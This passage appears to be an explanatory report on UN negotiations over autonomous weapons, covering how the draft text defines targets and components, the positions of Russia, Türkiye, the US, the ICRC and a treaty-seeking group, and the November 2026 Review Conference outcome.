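According to another United Nations transcript, the chair explained before the adoption how to treat targets that people describe only in general terms. If the people planning the attack have picked out a particular formation, they have determined a "specific group of targets". If they name only a class of targets and the system selects which objects in that class to attack, the system is covered. A Bonus shell seems to fall under the first case when a crew fires it at a column of tanks it has located,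 and under the second when the crew fires it at a wood where tanks might be. But the chair also said that a system's capabilities are what matter, and the shell has the same capabilities in both cases.

Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, but the final text requires only that the components operate together. Writing on EJIL: Talk!, Sari gives the example of a weather station that supplies a missile battery with data the battery could do without. The station was not part of the weapon under the old wording. Its status is less clear under the new wording, although the chair said the meaning was unchanged. If a network of drones and software found a target and fired an old howitzer without a person stepping in, the whole combination, including the howitzer, could qualify as a covered system. Sari adds that states might then have to legally review parts that are not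 weapons.

### The positions of governments

Nobody in Geneva argues openly for weapons without human control. Russia told the September meeting that human control was important for compliance with the law, but that each state should choose the forms and methods of that control. It saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Türkiye said the phrase "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

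The United States has objected to the word "control". Zamani quotes its statement that a focus on control "would obscure rather than clarify the genuine challenges", and its view that no fixed level of human judgement suits every situation. But in September the American delegation praised the new paragraphs on control as a critical advance. It wanted more work on how existing law applies, and voluntary exchanges between states about their practice. Jurist reported that the delegation preferred non-binding norms to a treaty at the November conference.

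The ICRC agrees that existing law applies, but wants to add to it. It proposed banning autonomous weapons triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", a phrase from the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines. It would let the remaining autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because other targets can become civilian again before the strike. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be taking children to school in the afternoon. The second rule would prohibit contact mines, but an artillery crew could still shell the bus while the soldiers were on it.

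Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the governments that wanted a treaty. Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that they proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Austria had argued in September that another round of discussion would not settle the open issues. Not all of these governments consider existing law empty, but they doubt that every army will interpret it the same way.

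The CCW's Review Conference opened on 16 November and ran into the morning of 21 November. It decided by consensus, so any of the CCW's 128 member states could block a decision. According to Løvold, the text still included the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" at about two o'clock on the last morning. By half past three, that phrase and the word "negotiate" had been removed, after Russia reportedly objected to both. Jurist reports that the experts have until 2028 to write an instrument and are then to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Governments will therefore write the clauses on control before they know whether those clauses will be binding.
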